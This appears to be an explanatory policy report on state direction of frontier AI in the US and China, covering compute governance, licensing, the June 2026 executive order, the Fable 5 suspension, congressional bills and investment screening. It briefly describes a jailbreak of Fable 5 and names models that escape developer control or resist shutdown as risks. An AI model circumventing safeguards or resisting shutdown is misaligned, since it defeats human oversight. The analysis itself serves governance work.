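# How governments direct frontier AI development: licences, ownership limits, localisation, public acquisition and staged technology import

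## What it means for a state to direct frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training runs that produce them. Private companies build most of these models, in both China and the United States. Development is still state-directed when a government sets its aims, participants or permissions, whoever owns the developer. A government can require a licence before a developer trains or releases a model, stop foreign investors from buying stakes in developers, and require chips or data to stay in the country. It can also award its own contracts to chosen firms, compel firms to serve it, or buy them. Some governments import a technology first and have domestic companies learn to make it in stages.

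Much of the argument for state direction concerns dangerous AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names the main fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): a cyberattack carried out with a model, a biological weapon built with its help, and a model that escapes its developers' control. A system counts as dangerous if it has any of these capabilities at a level that could do mass harm. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a wider definition, which also includes models that could substantially help to develop such a system and models that someone could modify into one. The wider definition is better for assessing who can build dangerous systems, since a model that automates AI research may let its holder build one. However, it also covers many more models, so any rule based on it is more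 burdensome.

### What goes into a frontier model

Training a model means adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer needs several things to produce the weights: compute (chips and the data-centre capacity to run them), training data, training methods, researchers who can apply and improve those methods, and capital.

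A government that wants to direct frontier AI development must be able to see, count and withhold an input to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates four inputs and the finished model on those properties, and on how few suppliers there are. The ratings are judgements and were not calculated with a formula.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
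|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Methods (algorithms) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Researchers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is the easiest input for a state to control because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a large one in early 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and the building that houses it needs permits and a power supply. A chip running one user's work cannot run another's at the same time, and its owner can cut a user off. Inspectors can count chips and look up their performance. Production is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

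Ideas are much harder to control. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and a training method is no easier to withdraw once published. Researchers are an intermediate case. A state can grant or refuse visas, but civil liberties rightly limit how far it can watch or confine people, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Barnett sees one advantage in how few people can advance the frontier, since a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme without somebody noticing. The table omits capital, but a big data centre can cost several billion dollars, and sums that large usually leave traces in share registers and bank records, which governments can use to regulate foreign investment.

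Even with compute, it is easier to find a data centre than to learn what it is being used for. A satellite photograph can show the building but not which models are inside, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Most AI development runs on chips rented from cloud companies, so to learn about a training run, a regulator needs those companies to identify their customers and report large jobs. A few data centres may also be hard to find because they are underground or inside other industrial plants.

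Model weights are hard to control physically. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a drive anyone can buy in a shop. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast he hosts, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If he is right, the table's "medium" rating for excludability is too high. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, and once it exists, no state can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. He concludes that the time to stop a dangerous model is before training. He also says that this sharp difference between training and running reflects how AI is built today and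 may blur.

### From private development to state ownership

State control over frontier AI development ranges from letting a company decide what to train and when to release it, under the same law as any other business, to owning the company. The 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the likely American route between the two as a staged escalation.

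State direction begins with visibility. Developers report large training runs, compute clusters and incidents, submit models for evaluation, and meet security requirements. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power to the government. The next stage is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over certain training runs or deployments, restricts the release of weights, or limits a risky capability to vetted users. Operational integration goes further. The developer runs classified projects in secure facilities, comes to depend on defence contracts, and gets priority for chips and power, while officials direct part of its capacity. The essay predicts outright seizure, or "hard nationalization", only if all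 these measures fail or a crisis intervenes.

The stages are more useful as a scale than as a timetable, because a later stage can begin before an earlier one is in place. Anthropic's Claude models were working in classified settings (the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026) before the US government had any settled procedure for deciding whether a company could release a model. Anthropic was therefore well into the integration stage when the permission stage barely existed. The executive order of June 2026 then created a voluntary channel for early government access to new models and rejected licensing. Formally, this is still the visibility stage, but the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation around major launches, which comes close to an informal review.

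Around 2024 some analysts began to call this kind of movement soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over AI companies that remain privately owned. They offered the term as a correction to forecasts of a new Manhattan Project, in which Washington would merge the leading laboratories into a single state programme. They argued, mostly on practical grounds, that a takeover would be difficult because the parent companies are among the largest in the world and have integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business. A takeover would also lead to years of litigation, and a government can meet most of its security aims by adding lesser powers one at a time. The reasoning seems sound, even to critics of state control, but the label is too broad. Drug makers and airlines are also subject to inspections and licences, and nobody calls them nationalised. The term fits only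 from about the point where officials decide what a company builds or whom it serves.

People disagree sharply about how far the state should go. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects calls for central management or ownership, which he says recur with every technological revolution. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private hands. Amodei's proposal falls under conditional permission. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), independent testers would examine new models and the government could block those it found unsafe.

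Any such power would need a statute to last, but the new Congress will lack the votes to override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. The executive is therefore left to improvise after each incident. The Cairo Review lists the events most likely to push it further: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

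### Steering in China

Chinese officials have more power over companies and less reason to take them over. The Cairo Review calls their approach state steering. Beijing can register models before release, review a company's cybersecurity, allocate compute, place orders through state-owned enterprises, and give administrative guidance, meaning instructions that influence companies without formally being law. With these powers, it can make a private laboratory serve national aims without changing who owns it.

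Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe how China directs AI development. The Communist Party leadership sets the direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans and targets, such as the 2017 plan to put the country at the forefront of AI by 2030. Provinces and cities then compete to carry out these plans, mostly through subsidies, tax breaks, grants and technology parks. Local officials also enforce rules less strictly in fields the central government wants to grow, and companies bargain with regulators over new rules.

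Ownership plays a small part in this. Cheng and Lim found that state bodies held an average of 6.17% of the equity in 15 companies that the science ministry had named "AI National Champions", as of December 2024. Ten of the 15 had no state equity at all, and the highest figure was 41.6%, at the camera maker Hikvision. These figures show that Beijing has not needed to buy control of the companies. But the ministry chose them between 2017 and 2019, so the list leaves out DeepSeek and other newer developers of large language models. A low shareholding is also weak evidence of independence. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in national political bodies, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not capture every channel of influence.

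Beijing also has reasons to avoid owning AI laboratories outright. Visible state ownership invites sanctions and suspicion abroad, and it slows decisions in a fast-moving field. The Cairo Review adds that a seized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Beijing might still act if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or if laboratories moved their training to offshore clusters beyond its reach. Even then, according to the essay, tighter licensing and mandatory government access would probably come before expropriation. Chinese officials may gradually stifle their companies through too much control, whereas American officials may not intervene until an emergency and then act hastily, on doubtful legal authority.

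### Three meanings of control

Talk of "controlling AI" conflates three separate questions, which concern domestic control, supplier control and the number of builders. Domestic control is a state's power over developers within its reach. Supplier control is a state's or company's power over those who depend on it for an input, such as chips. The number of builders is how many independent actors in the world can build a system with a given level of danger. China has a great deal of domestic control, but its developers remain exposed to foreign decisions about chips.

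A measure that strengthens a government's control over domestic AI companies can worsen the problem of having many developers. If Washington can hold back any American model at its discretion, as it temporarily did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, it gains power over American companies. But it also gives foreign customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, because Washington cannot withdraw a copy they already hold. The Cairo Review predicts this shift but gives no figures for it. If it happens, rival developers will get more money and attention, and more people will have a model they can modify.

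Supplier control has a similar weakness. It lasts only while the customer has no other source, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually escape it by making their own chips. The main question is how soon they could do so. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, which would leave suppliers a good deal of time.

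Better training methods may greatly reduce the compute needed to build a model, which would let more developers build one. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years, with the same training time. At the fast rate, it would need less than one. The fast rate is not a safe basis for a three-year projection, but the range shows how little is known about when the number of builders will jump.

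Barnett wants governments to keep the option of preventing anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so on his view the number of builders matters most. Amodei describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and emphasises how carefully each actor builds. Domestic control matters more on his view, but only in the countries that exercise it.

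Four questions apply to every instrument a government might use: whom does it cover, how would anyone notice a breach, what sanction follows, and what does it leave uncovered? Take a duty to report each training run above a set amount of compute. It covers developers within the state's jurisdiction that train at that scale. A cloud company can reveal a breach by reporting the job it rented chips for, but a developer with its own data centre is harder to catch. The sanction might be a fine or the loss of access to chips. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but not the loss of chips. The duty doesn't cover runs abroad, runs below the threshold, or anyone who obtains the finished weights. As methods improve, more of the dangerous runs fall below the threshold.

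## Licensing developers and releases

A licence is permission that a developer must hold before it may train, use, release or export an AI system. Many laws loosely called licensing instead let the developer go ahead unless officials stop it. The difference matters most when officials are slow, because a developer waiting for a licence cannot release its model, while one subject only to a blocking power can do so if officials don't act in time.

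*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences for frontier AI alongside safety standards and reporting duties. China now reviews models before their public release. The United States has a voluntary review, but in June 2026 it held back new models developed by two companies, even though it had no licensing statute. Members of Congress and others have made at least six proposals for firmer controls.

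### What triggers a licence

A licensing law needs criteria for which developers or models it covers. The usual options are the amount of training compute, the developer's revenue or research spending, and the abilities a model shows in tests.

Compute has the advantage that a developer knows how much a training run will use before it starts. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run typically achieves around 40% of that, so a cluster of 20,000 performs about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, the point at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can check the developer's calculation.

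However, any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Even at the slowest rate Barnett reports, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations by using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year. Legislators can lower the threshold, but then it covers more and more small developers. A compute threshold also misses anyone who modifies an existing open-weight model or uses distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), because both methods build on a large training run that somebody else paid for.

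Revenue and research spending are even easier to check, since companies already keep accounts. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test covers a rich laboratory that has not sold anything yet, and the two tests together exempt universities and most start-ups. But because they measure the company rather than the model, a developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt whatever its model could do, and so would someone who stole another developer's weights.

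Tested capability comes closest to what regulators care about. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the Treasury, working with two security agencies, sets a threshold using a classified benchmark, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the secrecy lets officials widen or narrow the scope of review without public notice. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Regulators cannot test a model before it exists, so they can use tested capability to decide whether using or releasing a model requires a licence, but not whether training one does. For training, they have to rely on compute, money or a forecast from earlier models.

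Combining the triggers makes sense. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which ones the government may block. A company that trains a large but harmless model would only have to pay for testing. The scheme would still miss small dangerous models, because nobody would have to test them.

### From application to withdrawal

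Once a model meets the trigger, the developer has to tell the regulator what it has built. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would require the developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. Access is more useful to a regulator than written reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a written risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps a separate one for its own use.

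Testers then try to make the model do dangerous things, such as exploit a software flaw or give useful advice on a pathogen. Amodei wants tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's checks on aircraft, and would accept tests run by either a government agency or private testers whom the government authorises and inspects. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

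The large developers already test their models before release and invite outsiders to do the same, but thezvi finds no consequence when a model does badly. A licence supplies one only if the law settles how much risk is too much, who has to prove it, and what happens when officials run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, in which developers could release a model once a deadline had passed. It concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. If developers instead had to wait for approval, a short-staffed agency could stall the whole industry by doing nothing.

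Officials can also approve a model with conditions, such as limiting it to vetted users, requiring better protection for the weights, or making the developer keep records of how customers use it. Anthropic already voluntarily keeps customer data for its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A licence need not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI rule.

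After release, the regulator depends on incident reports, inspections and, in Amodei's plan, independent evaluators who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, but according to thezvi, neither has fully delivered it, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

Withdrawal works only for models that stay on the developer's servers, as Fable 5 did, so a decision about an open-weight model is effective only if it is made before release.

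### Compulsory filing in China

China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), these rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a service to the public. The product must also display its filing number. Developers had completed the process for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. The provider is responsible for the model's outputs and training data, and the Administration can fine, suspend or blacklist the provider.

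Offering a service to the public triggers the review, regardless of the model's size or abilities. A modest chatbot needs a filing, while a far more capable model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff does not. The total of 700 counts only successful applications, so it does not show how many applications officials refused, how long officials took, or whether they ever found a dangerous capability.

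Graylin and Rosenwasser argue from these figures that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and the evidence for that seems good. It is weaker support for a safety licence, because much of the Chinese review serves to control content, and checking a chatbot for forbidden political statements is much easier than finding out whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

The European Union imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk but does not require approval before a model's release. Providers must assess those risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, and the EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. This approach relies heavily on companies reporting honestly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving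 RubyGems, possibly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

### The American order of June 2026

The order that Trump signed on 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop their classified benchmark. Agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for contact between developers and the government before a release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Those partners then get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

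The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed a window of up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The order also rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Formally, a company could ignore the arrangement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but notes how much it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Once officials have a list of the most capable models and a routine for examining them, they need only some other legal power to make the review a condition of release, and they found one within ten days.

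### Two releases held back

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export law, which the United States had previously applied to AI chips but never to a model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic employees who were not citizens. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

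Almost everything known about the reasons for the order to suspend access to Fable 5 comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the technique found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but this does not confirm Anthropic's view of the evidence, and the company had an obvious interest in playing the danger down.

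Even so, the procedure was poor, because Anthropic had no standard to meet and no one to appeal to. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could release anything, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. In the same statement, it repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

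Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of users vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as hoping that this kind of process would not "become the long-term default". On the same day, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. By 1 July the department had reversed the ban on Fable 5, less than three weeks after imposing it.

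For about a month, the United States therefore had something close to licensing for its best models, although the President had just signed an order that disclaimed licensing. The disclaimer covered only the voluntary framework and didn't limit the Commerce Department's use of export law. It also gave OpenAI little reason to refuse an informal request when officials had just shown how quickly they could shut down a rival.

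The day after the ban, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the ban, so the ban affected at most the timing and marketing of the release, though Graylin and Rosenwasser count it as the market's response to Washington. They also report that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, up from under 2% in late 2024. Most of that rise must have come before the ban, and price probably explains more of it than the ban does.

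### What the American proposals would do

Proposals for a statutory process come from both parties and from Anthropic. Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican, Mike Lawler. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, also has bipartisan support. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants AI companies to hold federal charters as banks do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill. On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises their clauses in the most detail.

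| Proposal | Coverage | Review | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | NSA, 30 days plus a possible 30 | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations, but may go ahead if the government misses its deadline | Introduced 10 November; before two House committees |
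| FRONTIER Act (Crowell & Moring) | Frontier developers | Independent audits, continuing safety assessments, incident reports | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, deployment or internal use that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | 11 co-sponsors; Democratic co-author rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill (Baker Botts) | Largest developers, by model size and by revenue or research spending | Registered outside evaluators, who report imminent listed risks within 72 hours | Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge that the model poses a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | Private draft |
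| Jayapal's charter framework (Broadband Breakfast) | All AI companies; Congress charters those worth $1 billion or more, a new authority the rest | Government test facilities for high-risk systems | No release of a high-risk system without approval; inspectors can order a shutdown; charters need renewal every 10 years | Framework published 1 October; no bill |
| Amodei's principles (Mynavi News) | Developers at or near the frontier | Risk assessments before training, internal use and release; tests by government or authorised third parties | Authorities can block release, training or internal use under a clear procedure | Essay; no bill text |

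Only Jayapal's framework is a full licensing system, requiring permission for the company itself as well as for its riskier products. Its requirements also go well beyond safety. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would need a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

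The American AI Security Act comes next closest. The developer has to wait up to 60 days, which is longer than the six-week delay to its next training run that Anthropic announced in November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After the deadline, the developer may release the model even if the NSA hasn't finished. An agency without enough staff could therefore delay dangerous models but not stop them, a weakness the Institute for Security and Technology also found in the CAISI proposal.

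The remaining proposals leave developers free to act until someone intervenes, and differ mainly in how much the government has to prove. Anthropic's draft requires the most proof. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. These limits make the power hard to abuse, but officials would also find it hard to use because they would have to show a judge a specific near-term disaster. Evidence that a model greatly speeds up AI research, one of the four dangers on Amodei's list in June, would not be enough by itself.

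Amodei's November essay is also broader than Anthropic's draft. He now wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the model reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards, whether or not a disaster is imminent. He would also let states pass stricter safety laws, whereas the draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A revised draft would help show whether Anthropic supports these positions.

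In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By mid-September they had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests. Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology design a testing process. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals only with withdrawing systems. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents.

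Some members of Congress think licensing is too permissive because a sufficiently careful company could still get permission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI outright, and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. They define superintelligence to include systems that can accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut them down. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to block models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, until safeguards are in place.

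None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities and under a hostile president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws that are less strict. These changes might make it a better safety law, but without Republican support it would have little chance of surviving a veto.

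### Three months of use inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and releases it to the public on 1 June. In between, the developer's researchers use it, partly to write code for the next model. These three months can be dangerous because the model may help to build a more capable successor, it may escape its developer's control, and a spy may copy the weights. The first risk is realistic because, by Amodei's account, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

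| Regime | Does it reach the model before 1 June? |
|---|---|
| China's filing rules | No, unless the company offers a service to the public. |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Doubtful. Most duties attach to models on the European market, and none requires approval. |
| US order of 2 June | From 2 May at the earliest, if the company takes part and shares the model with nobody else before release. |
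| US export law, as used on 12 June | Partly. Officials could bar foreign staff from using the model. |
| American AI Security Act | Reviewers would see it, but researchers could keep using it. |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Possibly. A judge could halt a model's "use", which may include use by its developer. |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Yes. The company needs a charter throughout, and inspectors could order a shutdown. |
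| Amodei's principles | Yes, from the first day. |

The review before release in the American AI Security Act may barely delay a company that plans ahead. For example, if the developer gave the model to the NSA on 1 April, the 60 days, including the extension, would end on 31 May, in time for the release. Its researchers would have had the model throughout. The bill would protect the public from the released product but would not address what the model did inside the company.

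An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act legally covers internal use, but the Secretary can use it only after learning of the danger, perhaps from an auditor, an incident report or an employee. If the developer's own staff haven't noticed a problem, probably no one would report it.

Amodei's scheme avoids this difficulty because the company must act without waiting for a warning. It would have to assess the risks before training the model and again before its researchers began to use it. It would then have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. If the wait began at the end of training, that work could not start until 30 April or 30 May. Researchers could study the model during the wait. Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days after training, during which its staff may still use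 a model for security and safety research if the company has judged it safe for internal use.

Enforcement is the weak point, because a regulator can easily see when a company releases a model but would struggle to see which model helped an engineer write a piece of code. To know whether the developer had waited, the regulator would need evaluators inside the company or access to its logs. This is one reason the dispute over "employee-like" access matters.

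### Objections to licensing

The investor David Sacks has mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and certification is one of the reasons a third manufacturer would find it hard to compete. A company with thousands of staff can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over a huge income, while a newcomer has to cover it from a much smaller one. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour regulation, accept that heavy-handed rules can entrench incumbents.

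High thresholds answer much of the objection that licensing favours incumbents. Under Anthropic's figures, the rules would not apply to a start-up that earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion a year on research. Few serious competitors at the frontier would stay below the research threshold for long, because training runs are expensive, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can also afford a safety team. Licensing can even be used to restrict incumbents. Jayapal's framework would prevent the companies that control chips and cloud computing from also owning the models that depend on them. It would be unwise to rely on this, however, because the same framework requires the largest companies to get their charters from Congress, and they have the most money to spend on lobbying.

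Open-weight developers have a better complaint. No developer can withdraw a model or shut it down after publishing its weights, so a licence that required this ability would in effect ban the open release of every model it covered. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, dozens of companies asked the US government in a joint letter to leave such models unrestricted. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its own closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). There may be good safety reasons for a ban, but its supporters should argue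 for it openly, because it would also remove some of the strongest competition that closed developers face.

Another worry is that officials often don't know enough about the technology to make good choices about complicated trade-offs. Amodei himself takes this seriously, and thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind about binding rules when the risks became more concrete, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how well AI could find security flaws.

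The number of reviews looks manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If each laboratory submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, officials would have two or three under way at any time. The load would grow quickly if every substantial modification also needed a review, as the American AI Security Act would require. Hiring reviewers is the harder problem, because they could earn far more at the companies they examine.

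Arbitrary decisions have been a practical concern since June. An official who can hold back a model worth billions of dollars can also reward friends and punish critics, and a classified threshold makes favouritism hard to detect. Amodei wants the power to block models limited to four named risks, with explicit protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's draft goes further by requiring a judge's agreement. If the company's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is right, the Commerce Department could not have met the draft's standard. That could count for or against the draft, depending on whose account of Fable 5 one believes, and the government has not published its evidence. A reasonable compromise would let officials suspend a model at once but require them to justify the decision to a court within days. This would have forced the Commerce Department to explain itself in June without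 leaving a dangerous model in use until a hearing.

Finally, an American licence does not bind Chinese laboratories, so opponents argue that regulation would slow only the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that China already makes its companies pass a review before they launch a product, so the United States would not be the only country regulating. This reply is only partly convincing, because the Chinese rules do not cover training or internal use, which Amodei now wants to regulate. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

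A country's licensing law can cover foreign developers that offer their models there. China's filing rules apply to services offered to the Chinese public, and Congress could forbid any company to sell an unreviewed model to Americans. Gottheimer has a separate bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Neither measure would stop a private user in the United States or elsewhere from downloading and running a foreign model's weights.

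## Limits on foreign ownership and investment

In addition to licensing what an AI developer does, a government may limit foreign ownership of it, because a large shareholder may be able to see its research, choose its directors or move its work abroad. In April 2026 China ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta had bought four months earlier. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team.

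### Caps, screening and orders to sell

The simplest limit is a fixed cap on foreign ownership. American law, for example, restricts foreign investors to 25% of an airline's voting shares. Anyone with access to the share register can check compliance, but a cap treats an allied pension fund and a hostile government alike. It also doesn't stop an investor who stays below the cap from negotiating a veto or a board seat.

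Investment screening lets governments review purchases one by one and block or undo them. Inbound screening covers foreign investment in domestic companies. Outbound screening covers domestic investment in companies abroad, usually to keep capital and expertise from a rival.

China reviews inbound investment under the *Foreign Investment Security Review Measures* (2020), issued by the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Commerce and in force since January 2021. A foreign buyer must file before the deal if it would gain control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet products. Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that a holding above 50% always counts as control. A smaller holding counts if its votes give the investor material influence over the board or the shareholders, as does any other arrangement that lets the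 investor influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. In military-related fields, the buyer must file whether or not it would gain control.

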